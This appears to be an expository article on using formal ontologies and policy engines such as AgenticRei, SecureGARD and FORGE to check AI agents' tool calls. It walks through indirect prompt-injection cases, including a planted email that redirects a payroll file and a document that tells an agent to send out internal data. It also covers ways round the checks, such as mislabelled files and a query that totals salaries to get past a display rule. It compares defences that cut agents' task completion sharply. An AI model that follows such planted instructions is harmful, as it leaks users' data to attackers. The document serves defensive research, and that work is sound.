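# Can formal ontologies specify permissible actions for autonomous AI agents?

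## What a formal ontology is and how one could govern an agent

A formal ontology describes what kinds of things exist in a domain and how they relate, in a logic that a program can reason with. Computer scientists borrowed the word from philosophy, where ontology is the study of what exists. *The Semantic Training Gap* (Chethan, 2026) credits the standard definition, "an explicit specification of a conceptualization", to the computer scientist Tom Gruber. Hospitals use ontologies to code diagnoses, and biologists use them to annotate genes.

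Since 2025 researchers have also proposed ontologies as rule books for AI agents, meaning language models that can send payments, read files or install software without a person approving each step. In these proposals the ontology defines the kinds of action, a policy marks which ones are allowed, and a program outside the language model checks each action before it happens. Judging whether this can work depends partly on logic and partly on lessons from four decades of building large ontologies by hand.

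### A small ontology of health records

Six axioms, an axiom being one statement in an ontology, are enough to show the parts:

1. Every health record is protected health information.
2. Every genetic test result is a health record.
3. Every treatment plan is a health record.
4. Every pediatric treatment plan is a treatment plan.
5. Every health record concerns at least one patient.
6. Nothing is both protected health information and a public document.

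"Health record" and "patient" are classes, and the members of a class are its instances. Ontology engineers usually write such axioms in a description logic, one of the family of formal languages that underlies the Web Ontology Language (OWL). In that notation, axiom 2 is GeneticTestResult ⊑ HealthRecord, where "⊑" means "is a subclass of". Axiom 5 is HealthRecord ⊑ ∃concerns.Patient, where the right-hand side means all things that concern at least one patient.

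The six axioms, which mention no particular file, make up the schema, or TBox. Statements about particular things, such as "file-17 is a genetic test result", make up the facts, or ABox.

A reasoner is a program that works on both. *Knowledge-based Drug Samples' Comparison* (2024) describes it as an algorithm that can validate and enrich an ontology. Given the one fact about file-17, a reasoner enriches the ontology by deriving that the file is a health record (axiom 2), that it is protected health information (axiom 1) and that it is not a public document (axiom 6). It also derives that the file concerns some patient, although nobody has entered which one.

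Anything true of all health records is therefore true of every genetic test result. This inheritance is a large part of why ontologies appeal to people who write rules. Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026), in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, point out that a rule against reading protected health information, written once for the top class, covers every subclass. If the hospital later adds a subclass, the rule covers it without being edited.

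An ontology "entails" a statement, meaning the statement follows from its axioms, when the statement is true in every model of those axioms. A model is any arrangement of things, however odd, in which all the axioms hold. *Completing and Debugging Ontologies* (2019) uses models to define two faults that a reasoner can find. Suppose the hospital adds an axiom that every blank consent form is both a health record and a public document. Axioms 1 and 6 now imply that nothing can be a blank consent form, so that class is empty in every model and the ontology is incoherent. It still has models, but none of them contain a blank consent form. Once somebody enters an actual blank consent form as a fact, no model remains and the ontology is inconsistent. The reasoner can detect the clash but cannot identify which axiom was the mistake.

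### Open worlds and default-deny

Suppose the ontology contains no facts about file-30. Neither "file-30 is a health record" nor its negation follows, because file-30 is a health record in some models of the ontology but not in others. Ontology languages treat such a statement as unknown rather than false, a convention called the open-world assumption. A payroll database normally uses the opposite convention, the closed-world assumption, so a person missing from the table is treated as not being an employee. The open-world assumption is sensible for science, since a gene with no recorded function may well have one.

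An enforcement system must either allow an action or block it, so it cannot leave the answer as "unknown". Suppose the only rule prohibits reading protected health information, and file-30 is a genetic test result that nobody has labelled. No prohibition on reading file-30 follows, so if the system treats the lack of a prohibition as permission, the agent reads it. Designers therefore add a closed-world rule on top of the ontology that refuses any action unless a permission for it follows. Security engineers have recommended this approach, called default-deny, since the 1960s, because users complain about wrongful refusals, whereas wrongful permissions can go unnoticed in normal use.

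Default-deny applies a closed-world assumption only to permissions, while the underlying ontology remains open-world. How much protection it provides depends on how the permissions are worded. If agents may read public documents, they cannot read file-30 until someone establishes that it is public. If agents may read any file except protected health information, they can read file-30 despite default-deny, because nothing establishes that the exception applies. Joshi and colleagues rightly criticize plain rule lists for leaving a record type unprotected if it is missing from the list, until a human notices. An ontology has the same weakness when a broad permission carries an exception like this one, because a record type that nobody has placed under "health record" goes unprotected.

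### From the model's request to the verdict

A language-model agent is a language model running in a loop. At each step, the model receives a text containing the user's request and the results so far, and selects the next action (*Ontology-to-tools compilation for executable semantic constraint enforcement in LLM agents*, 2026). The result of that action is added to the text for the next step. The agent takes most actions by calling tools, which are functions with typed arguments. A tool call is a structured request to run a tool, for instance send_payment with an amount and a recipient. Under the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to other software, each tool has a name and a schema of the parameters it expects.

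A schema check of this sort catches an amount that is not a number but not a valid-looking payment that should never happen. Xiong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *SecureGARD*, represent a tool call as an interface and its parameters, and observe that this does not specify what the action does or what must be true before it runs. Two tools with different names may do the same thing, so a rule that names only one does not cover the other.

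The policy engine is the program that sits between the agent and its tools and checks each call before it runs. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a joint guide by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other security agencies from a total of five countries, recommends a central decision point for every request. The agencies warn that if a system checks permissions only at startup, an attacker can exploit permissions that are out of date. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, has offered a commercial policy engine since March 2026, according to its *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). The AWS gateway intercepts traffic between the agent and its tools, and blocks all of it by default once a customer attaches a policy.

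None of this requires an ontology. The sample rule in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* specifies one refund tool, one user, John, and a maximum amount, and the engine only compares values. An ontology lets the rule refer to kinds of things rather than individual tools and users.

AgenticRei, the prototype by Joshi and colleagues, illustrates how a formal ontology could govern an agent. Suppose a clinic runs an assistant agent under a policy that no agent may read protected health information, and a user asks it to summarize file-17.

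1. The model outputs a call to read_document with file-17 as its argument, and the agent framework checks the call against the tool's schema.
2. An extractor turns the call into a triple of subject, action and resource: the assistant, read, file-17. It adds the file's class, genetic test result.
3. The engine looks for matching rules. It worked out the consequences of the subclass axioms when it loaded them, so it already treats genetic test results as protected health information, and the prohibition matches.
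4. The verdict is "prohibit". The software around the agent withholds the call and returns a message about the policy violation to the model.

The language model plays no part in steps 2 to 4, so if an attacker plants hostile instructions in a web page or an email, the model may attempt the call, but the call will still be refused. If a permission had matched, the call would have run, and the agent would have received any duties attached to the permission. If no rule had matched, the verdict would have been "default-deny", which the engine also returns after a timeout or an internal error. In preliminary measurements on a single machine, a decision took under 10 milliseconds, so speed is not a serious objection.

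The whole sequence depends on the label "genetic test result", which a person or program attached to file-17 beforehand. The reasoner does not open the file to check that the label is correct.

Other designs return more than yes or no. In SecureGARD, the schema lists the conditions that each class of action requires and the conditions it brings about. The designers freeze the schema before deployment, while the facts change as the agent works. The missing conditions for an action x are M = Req(x) \ State(A), where Req(x) is the set of conditions that x requires and State(A) is the set that the current facts A establish. An action is forbidden if it is outside the agent's authority, ready if it is within that authority and M is empty, and waiting otherwise. A payment that requires a verified recipient could therefore wait while the agent verifies the recipient. *Sapien* (2026) also tries to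 keep a refusal from ending the task. Its engine puts the active policy into the model's context, which helps the agent plan calls that will pass.

### Kind, permission and rightness

A verdict on an action can seem to settle three questions at once: what kind of action it is, whether it is allowed, and whether the rule that allows it is right.

The health-record ontology classifies reading file-17 as reading protected health information, but its six axioms don't determine whether that is permitted. A clinic that lets every agent read patient files and one that lets none do so could both use these axioms without contradiction. To decide whether the call is allowed, someone has to add permissions and prohibitions, either in the ontology language itself, as Joshi and colleagues do, or in a separate policy language.

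None of this machinery can determine whether the rule is right. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) proves that a certain agent architecture preserves every declared invariant. An invariant is a condition that must hold in every state the system can reach, such as "total spending never exceeds the budget". Sterling excludes badly specified invariants from the scope of the proof because the system will enforce those too.

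In the AWS refund example, the stated requirement limits refunds to $500 or less, but the rule printed beneath it permits only amounts below $500. An engine that applied the rule correctly would stop John from refunding exactly $500 every time, even though the requirement allows it.

### The argument from the historical record

People have tried to write down large domains in logic before, and the following projects are the usual points of reference.

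- Cyc, begun in 1984, is an attempt to encode common-sense knowledge by hand.
- SUMO, the Suggested Upper Merged Ontology, supplies very general classes, with dozens of ontologies for particular domains beneath them.
- SNOMED CT is a clinical terminology that SNOMED International (2025) describes as a common language for indexing, storing, retrieving and aggregating clinical data.
- The Gene Ontology, the subject of a recent report by Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues (2025), in *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026*, classifies what genes and their products do.
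- Basic Formal Ontology is a template of abstract categories, such as process and role, under which experts build ontologies of their own fields.

The case against ontologies as rule books for agents draws on this experience:

1. Large hand-built ontologies met limits of coverage, consistency, upkeep and borderline cases.
2. Governing an agent's actions with an ontology needs the same work of classification.
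3. So action rules will meet the same limits.

The clinic example gives premise 2 some support. Before the engine could refuse anything, someone had to decide that genetic test results are health records, and someone had to label the file. But the conclusion follows only if classifying caused the limits. If the early projects' ambition or size caused them, a modest rule book might not have them. The argument generalizes from past cases, and it may well be stronger for some limits than for others.

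One reply is that an agent's domain can be far narrower than medicine or common sense. Each of Chethan's six factory ontologies, for example, is a file of 700 to 770 lines of plain data, without the full axioms of OWL, and five of them describe a site with six stations and four products. An engineer could check such a file against the shop floor. Chethan leaves plants with fifty or more stations to future work.

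An agent with few tools can still have a broad domain. The clinic's read_document tool, for example, can take any file in the building as its argument. Joshi and colleagues use their own health classes as an illustrative stand-in for a production ontology, like those others have built on SNOMED CT. A rule book that uses SNOMED CT also inherits its gaps. In finance, they found mature ontologies of transactions and parties, but these have no native classes for agent actions or for the threshold above which an agent needs approval, so someone would have to write them.

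Another reply is that an incomplete ontology may be a nuisance rather than a danger if its errors lead to refusals. While a gap in Cyc leaves a question unanswered, a gap in a default-deny rule book can stop the action and bring in a person, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend for uncertain cases.

Default-deny seems right for missing classes, though it leaves some work undone. That matters because people under pressure tend to loosen controls. Joshi and colleagues describe financial firms that relax confirmation requirements and raise autonomy thresholds step by step, until a system has high-risk powers but still runs under the rules of a cautious pilot project. Default-deny also does not protect against a wrong label. If someone files a genetic test result as a public document and nothing else in the facts contradicts that label, a permission to read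 public documents matches, and the call runs.

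## Writing permissions, prohibitions and duties in an ontology

Adding rules of conduct to the health-record ontology means turning "may", "must not" and "must" into statements a program can process. Logicians do this with operators that apply to whole sentences. AgenticRei instead gives each rule a name and describes it in the ontology like any other thing.

### Operators and named rules

Deontic logic is the branch of logic that deals with obligation, permission and prohibition. It usually starts from a single operator, O, where Op means "it is obligatory that p" and p is a sentence such as "the agent files a report". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), logicians commonly define the other notions from this one:

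- Forbidden: Fp = O¬p, meaning that the negation of p is obligatory.
- Permitted: Pp = ¬O¬p, meaning that the negation of p is not obligatory.

Under these definitions, "permitted" means the same as "not forbidden". In standard deontic logic, the most studied system, Op also implies Pp, so nobody can have a duty to do something forbidden.

Kagal, Finin and Joshi introduced Rei, the policy language behind AgenticRei, in *A Policy Language for a Pervasive Computing Environment* (2003). They designed it for places where people carry phones and laptops from one network to another. Rei has four kinds of rule: permissions (which they called rights), prohibitions, obligations and dispensations. A dispensation waives an existing obligation, such as when a man no longer has to pay alimony because his former wife has remarried.

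AgenticRei stores such rules as facts. In its policy on health data, Proh_ReadPHI is an instance of the class Prohibition, just as file-17 is an instance of a class of genetic test results. Further facts specify the rule's actor (any agent), action (reading) and condition (the resource is protected health information). Because the rule has a name, other facts can refer to it, for example to give another rule priority over it.

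The drawback is that the deontic notions are not linked unless someone programs the links in. The reasoner treats Permission and Prohibition as classes with no special connection, so a policy can both permit and prohibit the same action without contradiction. The absence of a prohibition isn't a permission either, since AgenticRei refuses any action that no rule permits.

The lack of a rule that "must" implies "may" causes a problem in one of the policies that Joshi and colleagues print. The policy permits agents to install software on managed machines and requires them to notify the chief information security officer afterwards. But it denies everything it does not explicitly permit, and it does not explicitly permit notifying anyone. Taken literally, it would block the notification it requires. A real deployment would presumably grant the permission in another policy. In standard deontic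 logic, the duty to notify would itself imply permission to notify.

### Duties and priorities in AgenticRei

AgenticRei checks messages to other agents the same way it checks tool calls. If a permission and a prohibition both match the same subject, action and resource, the engine looks for a fact that ranks one above the other. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, one rule prohibits exporting any regulated dataset. Another permits the export if the agent presents a credential from a named compliance authority, and a priority fact ranks this permission above the prohibition. The extractor discards credentials from any other issuer before they reach the engine.

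When a permission carries a duty, the software registers the duty with a deadline before it returns the result of the action. It then adds the duty's text to the result the model receives. So the software can guarantee that the duty is recorded, but relies on the agent to perform it. If the deadline passes, the software triggers an escalation.

The prototype checks credentials by comparing the issuer's name, without verifying a cryptographic signature. Its designers are still connecting it to production agent frameworks. It reaches a decision in under 10 milliseconds, of which the database query takes less than 1 millisecond and communication between programs takes the rest. These preliminary figures are weak evidence of how fast it would run with an ontology the size of SNOMED CT.

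### Four payments

The most elaborate policy governs an agent that makes payments. Joshi and colleagues describe its three requirements in prose. The agent must not execute a high-value transaction on its own. Approval from a treasury officer lifts that ban. Any permitted transaction above the regulatory reporting threshold carries a duty to file a Currency Transaction Report under the US Bank Secrecy Act.

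The printed code contains one prohibition, on high-value payments, and one permission, for payments with treasury approval. The permission has priority over the prohibition and carries the reporting duty. Applying these rules to the four possible cases gives the following verdicts:

| Payment | Treasury approval | Matching rules | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| High value | Yes | Prohibition and permission | Permit, with a duty to report |
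| High value | No | Prohibition | Prohibit |
| Low value | Yes | Permission | Permit, with a duty to report |
| Low value | No | None | Default-deny |

The code matches the prose for high-value payments but not for low-value ones. The prose does not prohibit the agent from making small payments without approval, and small payments are presumably much of the reason for having such an agent. But the only permission in the code requires treasury approval, so default-deny would block every routine payment.

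The reporting duty is also too broad. The code contains no amount or reporting threshold, and the duty applies to every payment that the permission covers. An approved payment of $20 would therefore require a report to FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crimes bureau. The only exception is a dispensation, which waives the report when the recipient belongs to a class of exempt persons.

Joshi and colleagues kept this illustrative example deliberately small, so they may have left out rules that a working policy would include. Both faults also make the policy too cautious rather than too permissive. Still, a reasoner would find no contradiction in this policy, because a missing permission is not a logical error. Someone has to work through cases like these to notice that a permission is missing.

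The author could fix this in a few lines by defining a class of low-value payments and permitting the agent to make them. The author could also define a class of reportable payments and attach the reporting duty only to those. Permitting "any payment not known to be high-value" would be a mistake, because it would allow a large payment that nobody had labelled.

Two other omissions in the code are less safe. The approval condition checks who issued the agent's credential but doesn't tie the credential to a particular payment. Unless another part of the system does, approval for a $50,000 payment to a supplier would also satisfy the condition for a $5 million payment to someone else.

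Joshi and colleagues present the policy as a remedy for the gradual loosening of controls, because raising the agent's spending threshold becomes a policy change that an auditor can see. In the printed example, however, the extractor labels a payment as high-value before the engine evaluates it. If the threshold is a number in the extractor's settings, someone could raise it without changing the policy. The ontology would have to define "high-value" by an amount for an auditor to see the change there.

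### Rules per tool and rules per class

The prohibition on reading protected health information also covers any subclass that the hospital adds later, such as genome sequences, because subclasses inherit it. It does not cover a genome sequence that someone has misclassified as an invoice, because no chain of subclass axioms leads from invoices to protected health information.

Inheritance can reduce the number of statements an ontology needs to express prohibitions. Suppose a clinic's agents have 12 tools that can open or copy a record, and 40 types of record are protected. If each rule names one tool and one record type, the clinic needs 12 × 40 = 480 prohibitions. With classes, it needs 53 statements: one prohibition, 12 statements that classify the tools and 40 that classify the record types. Protecting a new record type then takes one more statement instead of 12 more prohibitions.

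The number of statements saved depends on how many tools and record types there are. With three tools and two record types, both methods need six statements: one needs 3 × 2 rules, and the other needs 1 + 3 + 2 statements.

The figure of 480 also overstates the ontology's advantage, since many policy languages let a single rule contain a list. One rule could list all 12 tools and all 40 record types, for 52 entries. Classes help when several rules use the same lists. Ten such rules would contain 520 entries, whereas ten rules about classes would need 62 statements (52 for class membership and 10 for the rules). But a policy engine with named groups would also need only 62, without a formal ontology. The ontology adds the ability to derive membership from other axioms and to detect contradictions, such as a consent form that is both public and protected.

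Default-deny, which refuses any action that isn't explicitly permitted, can make even the groups unnecessary. If an agent may read only public documents, one permission is enough, without a list of the 40 protected types. A prohibition changes the outcome only where a broader permission would otherwise allow the call.

### What simpler engines can express

Joshi and colleagues argue that other policy engines cannot express much of what organizations need. They discuss XACML, an older standard for access control; Rego, the language of the Open Policy Agent engine; and Cedar, the language in which the AWS refund rule is written. They are partly right, but several of the gaps have workarounds.

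Class hierarchies are the clearest case. A Cedar rule can cover everything "in" a group, including whatever sits lower in that group's hierarchy, although the paper states that a Cedar author must name each resource type or maintain a separate list. Authors can group actions as well. A clinic could put its record types into such a hierarchy and write one prohibition for all of them. The application must supply the relevant part of the hierarchy with each request, as Cedar's documentation explains. Cedar also has no reasoner to infer that a file belongs to a group when nobody has put it there.

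Cedar and Rei also handle exceptions differently. In Cedar, a matching "forbid" rule always defeats a matching "permit" rule, so a permission for approved exports could never override the general ban. But the policy writer can add an "unless" clause to the ban that names the trusted issuer. This gives the same verdicts as the export policy that Joshi and colleagues say a flat-list engine cannot express. Their point holds instead because the ban's owner must edit it for every new exception, whereas in Rei a separate rule and a priority fact can add the exception. That is useful when several departments write policy, but awkward when nobody can keep track of the priorities.

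AgenticRei's case is strongest for duties, because Cedar and Rego have no construct for them. A Rego author would have to write a separate rule that checks, for example, whether a log entry exists, and then connect it to the permission by hand. A Cedar author could attach a note such as "notify the security officer" to a permission. Cedar stores the note without evaluating it and reports which policies determined the verdict, so the application could look up the note and track the duty. The developer would have to write the tracking software, but AgenticRei also relies on ordinary software to track duties.

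XACML can already attach obligations to a decision. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge this, although their abstract groups XACML with engines that only permit and prohibit. These obligations are instructions to the enforcing software, and XACML has no built-in way to track whether anyone carried them out. XACML resolves conflicts with a method chosen for a whole set of policies, while Rei can rank one named rule above another.

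A plain list is easier to write and check than an ontology when an agent has a few tools, one policy owner and no duties to track. Many rules for agents only compare an amount with a limit, and a class hierarchy does not improve such rules.

### Actions with parts and actions with histories

A triple of subject, action and resource suits a call that opens one file. It suits a database query less well, because one query can use several pieces of data in different ways. *ARGOS* (Pathirage, Seneviratne and McGuinness, 2025) addresses queries that language models write in SQL, the standard database language. Its ontology represents a query's parts, links each to the table or column it uses, and distinguishes data that the query displays from data that it only processes. For example, a query might list employees' names and total their salaries but use department numbers only to select the rows.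 An administrator could let an agent filter by department numbers but forbid it to display them.

The designers used 25 questions to test whether ARGOS could represent database schemas, policies and violations, and it answered all of them. This is evidence that ARGOS can represent the cases they chose, but the test did not measure its resistance to attack.

One of the seven printed rules detects a forbidden display of a column only when the column is not directly inside a function. An agent that may not display salaries could therefore apparently still request their sum, and if the query selects only one employee, the sum is that person's salary. The designers suggest that users could add a separate category for sums and averages, which would allow a stricter rule.

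ARGOS also converts every permission into prohibitions before it reasons, because its rules detect only violations. If someone later adds a column to the database, no prohibition covers the new column until the system repeats the conversion.

Other actions are harmless or harmful depending on what came before them. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, give the example of an agent that summarizes a vendor's document. Hidden text in the document tells the agent to send internal data to an outside address. The agent reads a sensitive file and then tries to send an email. Their system, FORGE, records which events may have influenced which others, and applies this rule:

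`Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).`

The rule means "deny action a if it sends something outside, was influenced by untrusted input, and carries sensitive data". Two more rules define "tainted". The first marks untrusted input as tainted, and the second marks any event that depends on a tainted event. The engine applies the second repeatedly, so it can follow the influence through any number of steps. The same email would go through if its text depended only on a public document.

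FORGE uses Datalog, a rule language originally developed for databases. Evaluation always ends, with a single result for any finite set of facts. Joshi and colleagues point out that an earlier Datalog system by several of the same researchers supports neither duties nor reasoning over ontologies. Basic class inheritance would be easy to add because it takes only two rules: a thing belongs to the class on its label, and a member of a class also belongs to every class directly above it. The fifth axiom of the health-record ontology implies that a record concerns some patient, even if nobody has named one. Plain Datalog can't derive this, but few decisions about tool calls would depend on it.

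For many agents, the history of inputs and outputs may matter more than a detailed class hierarchy. AgenticRei evaluates each action separately, so its policy could prohibit the email only if another program had already added the relevant history to the facts.

### Duties that follow a broken duty

The philosopher Roderick Chisholm published a puzzle in 1963 that still troubles attempts to reason about duties. In the original, Jones ought to go and help his neighbors, and ought to tell them he is coming if he goes. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them. He doesn't go. The same pattern arises for an agent with a report to file:

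1. The agent ought to file the report on time: Of.
2. It ought to be that, if the agent files on time, it sends no late notice: O(f → ¬n).
3. If the agent does not file on time, it ought to send a late notice: ¬f → On.
4. The agent does not file on time: ¬f.

These ordinary instructions contradict each other in standard deontic logic, even though they seem consistent. In that logic, if a conditional is obligatory and its first part is obligatory, its second part is obligatory too. Lines 1 and 2 therefore give O¬n (the agent must not send a late notice). Lines 3 and 4 give On (the agent must send one). The system rules out conflicting duties, so O¬n and On cannot both hold.

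Rewriting the conditionals does not help much. If line 3 becomes O(¬f → n), it follows from line 1 alone, so it adds no instruction. If line 2 becomes f → O¬n, it follows from line 4. Another option is to let duties conflict, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* explains that in the usual family of deontic logics a single conflict would make everything both obligatory and forbidden.

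Many logicians instead write line 3 as a conditional obligation, O(n | ¬f), "given that the agent is late, it ought to send a notice". They disagree about when this produces an actual duty. Some hold that it does so whenever the condition is true. But in Forrester's 1984 example, if Doe is going to kill his mother, he ought to kill her gently. On this view, the mere fact that he will kill her would give him a duty to kill her gently, which is hard to accept. Others derive duties only from other duties, but then a late agent never acquires a duty to send the notice.

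The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a compromise in which the duty arises only when the condition is settled, meaning that nobody can change it any longer. This works well for deadlines. Before the deadline, the agent ought to file on time. If it misses the deadline, it can no longer file on time and ought to send the notice. The two duties apply at different times, so they don't clash.

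Rules without deadlines are harder to handle. Suppose no agent may hold administrator rights, and any agent that does hold them must appear in a security register. An agent that holds them breaks the first rule and is subject to the second, but it could still give up the rights. In 2002, Carmo and Jones proposed distinguishing ideal duties from actual ones. One objection, given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that it is unclear which kind should guide action. A rule book can settle this by stating that the agent must give up the rights and must appear in the register until it does.

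AgenticRei avoids the contradiction because it looks up the duties attached to a permission instead of deriving new duties by combining old ones. Ordinary software handles a missed deadline. Chisholm's puzzle is therefore a serious obstacle for a system that derives an agent's duties by logic, but a much smaller one for a lookup engine. However, a lookup engine can assign duties that no agent could fulfil. In an example from Kagal and colleagues, one policy obliges Mary to write a report while another prohibits her from writing it. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that Rei still lacks a check for such conflicts before deployment.

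### Exceptions

Description logics are monotonic, which means that adding a statement never withdraws a conclusion. This makes most rules about conduct awkward to state as axioms, because they have exceptions. Suppose the clinic writes that every reading of protected health information is a forbidden action. It then adds that every emergency reading is a reading of protected health information, and that no emergency reading is forbidden. The later axioms don't override the first, so together they imply that nothing can be an emergency reading, and recording one makes the ontology inconsistent.

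The clinic could write the exception into the rule by forbidding every reading that is not an emergency reading. Under the open-world assumption, however, the reasoner infers that a reading is forbidden only if the ontology states or implies that it is not an emergency reading. Someone would have to ensure this for every ordinary reading, and edit the rule whenever the clinic recognized another exception.

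Datalog engines handle exceptions by treating any fact they cannot derive as false. Palumbo and colleagues give the rule `Deny(a) :- ProtectedAPICall(a), not HasApproval(a)`, which blocks a protected call unless an approval is on record. Once someone adds the approval, the denial no longer follows. They use stratified Datalog, which means the engine works out all the approvals before it applies the `not`, so a denial cannot affect the approvals it depends on.

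Whether this convention is safe depends on which fact is missing. A missing approval leads to a refusal. But if a sensitive file is not recorded as sensitive, the denial in the email rule does not apply, and the email may go out if the system allows actions by default. FORGE's guarantees assume that the facts are accurate.

AgenticRei handles exceptions by assigning priorities to rules. In the export example, the prohibition still matches after the agent presents its credential, but the permission matches too. A separate step compares their priorities and selects the permission. The ontology's class axioms establish that the dataset is regulated, but they do not by themselves entail that this agent may export it. That decision depends on the priority step, which can let one rule override another.

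### A standard vocabulary for norms

In 2021, the standards body IEEE published IEEE 7007-2021, an ontology of norms for robots. *Standardizing an Ontology for Ethically Aligned Robotic and Autonomous Systems* (Houghtaling, Fiorini et al., 2023) describes its five parts. A top-level ontology defines general categories such as agents and plans. The other four cover norms and ethical principles; data privacy; transparency and accountability; and violations of norms. The standard defines what a norm or a violation is, but it doesn't prescribe particular norms or a way to implement them, so engineers who adopt it still have to write the rules.

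The working group illustrates this with a robot that advises rescue teams during floods. Its developers add one obligation, to send emergency services to areas at high risk of flooding, and one prohibition, on evacuating people into an unsafe area. They write the prohibition as a rule: if an area is unsafe and is the destination of an evacuation, the norm becomes "activated" and the action "disabled". A rule of this form has no built-in way to allow exceptions, such as when every reachable area is unsafe but one is less dangerous than the rest. The standard has a category for ethical dilemmas, including conflicts between norms, so a system can at least record that it faces one.

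The group wrote the axioms in a first-order logic that is more expressive than OWL, so OWL can reproduce only some of them. The vocabulary is also not entirely neutral, since its axioms prevent anyone from assigning responsibility for a violation to an autonomous system acting alone, on the grounds that such a system has neither legal personality nor moral agency. A developer who disagreed would have to change the ontology before writing any norms.

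## Matching an agent's tool calls to the ontology's classes

Grounding means deciding which class of the ontology a particular tool call, object or person belongs to. A policy engine cannot apply any rule until a person or a program has done this. A mistake can lead the engine to permit an action it should refuse, as when a genetic test result is filed as a public document.

Suppose a rule lets an agent pay only approved suppliers. A fraudster sends an invoice under an approved supplier's name, and the extractor matches the fraudster's account to that supplier. The engine permits the payment. Its log records a valid derivation from the premises that the recipient is an approved supplier and that agents may pay approved suppliers. An auditor who checks each inference will find no mistake. If the extractor misidentifies the recipient as approved in 2% of forbidden payments, the engine will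 permit that 2%, even if someone has proved that it applies the rule correctly.

A single call can raise several grounding questions, and they differ in difficulty:

- **The tool.** An engineer can decide once that send_payment is a kind of payment, and a colleague can check the decision.
- **The arguments.** Whether an account number belongs to an approved supplier needs an answer at every call. The model chose the number, perhaps after reading a hostile email.
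- **The circumstances.** Whether an officer has approved this payment can change from one minute to the next.

### SecureGARD's path from call to verdict

SecureGARD, the system by Xiong and colleagues that can return "waiting" as well as "ready" and "forbidden", represents all of these explicitly. It receives a call (u, θ), where u is the tool and θ its arguments, and turns it into an action x = ⟨a, E, R, C⟩:

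- a is the action's class, such as SendEmailAction.
- E is the set of effects the action has.
- R gives the role of each argument, such as recipient or attachment.
- C is the context, including where each argument came from and whether the call belongs to the agent's current plan.

Two email tools with different names can share the class SendEmailAction, so a rule about that class covers both.

The schema connects classes of action to states of the world through four relations:

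| Relation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| requires(a, s) | State s must hold before action a runs |
| establishes(a, s) | State s holds once a has succeeded |
| invalidates(a, s) | State s no longer holds once a has succeeded |
| observes(a, s) | The output of a can show whether s holds |

The engine first compares the action with the execution boundary, Xiong and colleagues' term for a set of limits derived from the user's request, the tools' capabilities and the origin of the arguments. One fixed axiom, for instance, forbids any action that changes something unless it serves the user's original goal or an approved change of plan. An action outside the boundary is forbidden. Any other action is ready to run if the current facts A establish everything it requires, and waits if they do not.

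After an action succeeds, the engine updates the facts:

A′ = (A \ Inv(x)) ∪ Est(x) ∪ Obs(x, o)

After a tool call, the system removes the states that the action invalidates and adds those that the action establishes or the tool's output confirms. Only structured output can confirm a state, so the model's own claims and free text from an email or a web page never become facts.

### The misaddressed payroll file

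Xiong and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a user who asks an agent to send payroll.pdf to Dora. An email that the agent reads gives an attacker's address as Dora's and adds that the address is already verified. An unprotected agent might believe it. SecureGARD handles the case as follows:

1. The model calls the email tool with the attacker's address, and the grounding step classifies the call as SendEmailAction.
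2. The schema says that SendEmailAction requires the state VerifiedRecipient. No fact establishes that this address is Dora's, and the email's claim cannot create one. The call waits.
3. The schema lists a contact lookup as an action that observes VerifiedRecipient. The agent proposes the lookup, which passes the same checks and runs.
4. The lookup returns a different address for Dora. The engine checks the original call again, finds the conflict and forbids it.

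The logic is simple, but it depends on the earlier judgments that the contact list is trustworthy and that the call is an instance of SendEmailAction. If an attacker had changed Dora's entry, the same four steps would have approved the wrong address. If the grounding step had classified the call as saving a draft, the requirement for a verified recipient might not have applied.

Xiong and colleagues specify what the grounding step produces but do not explain how it picks a class or report how often it picks the wrong one. A buyer of such a system would need that error rate more than any other figure.

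### Results on three benchmarks

The tests used three collections of simulated tasks. AgentDojo covers office work, banking, messaging and travel. Agent Security Bench (ASB) covers a wider range of agents, and the researchers used only the part that matched their threat model. AgentDyn has changing environments with unfamiliar tools. The attacked runs used indirect prompt injection, in which hostile instructions are planted in material the agent reads. An attack succeeds if the agent achieves the attacker's goal.

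No attack succeeded against SecureGARD on any of the three benchmarks with either of the two main models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.8-Flash. The price was a large loss of ordinary usefulness, as the results for Qwen3.8-Flash show:

| Defence | AgentDojo: tasks completed without attack | AgentDojo: successful attacks | AgentDyn: tasks completed without attack | AgentDyn: successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
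| None | 87.3% | 2.8% | 73.3% | 2.2% |
| Tool Filter | 53.1% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Progent | 67.3% | 2.5% | 15.0% | 0.2% |
| DRIFT | 65.7% | 0.4% | 11.7% | 0.0% |
| CaMeL | 29.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| SecureGARD | 61.4% | 0.0% | 26.7% | 0.0% |

Tool Filter restricts which tools the agent can use, and Progent enforces privilege rules on those tools. DRIFT uses changing rules and isolates injected text. CaMeL tracks where data came from and where it may go.

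SecureGARD completed more AgentDyn tasks than any other defence, but only slightly more than a third as many as the unprotected agent. An attack rate of zero means little without the completion rate, since CaMeL and Tool Filter also reached zero on AgentDyn but their agents completed no tasks.

With Qwen3.8-Flash on AgentDyn, SecureGARD removed a 2.2% attack risk but lowered task completion by 46.6 percentage points. Many companies would refuse that tradeoff unless a single successful attack could be very expensive.

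The trade-off looks much better for GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024 that is easier to hijack. On AgentDojo, SecureGARD cut the share of successful attacks against it from 27.3% to zero, while its completion of harmless tasks fell only from 67.4% to 58.8%. Its completion of tasks under attack rose from 37.3% to 61.6%, because a hijacked agent often fails at its real task too. The defence does not always reduce usefulness. On ASB, Qwen3.8-Flash completed 35.3% of harmless tasks with SecureGARD and 23.7% without it.

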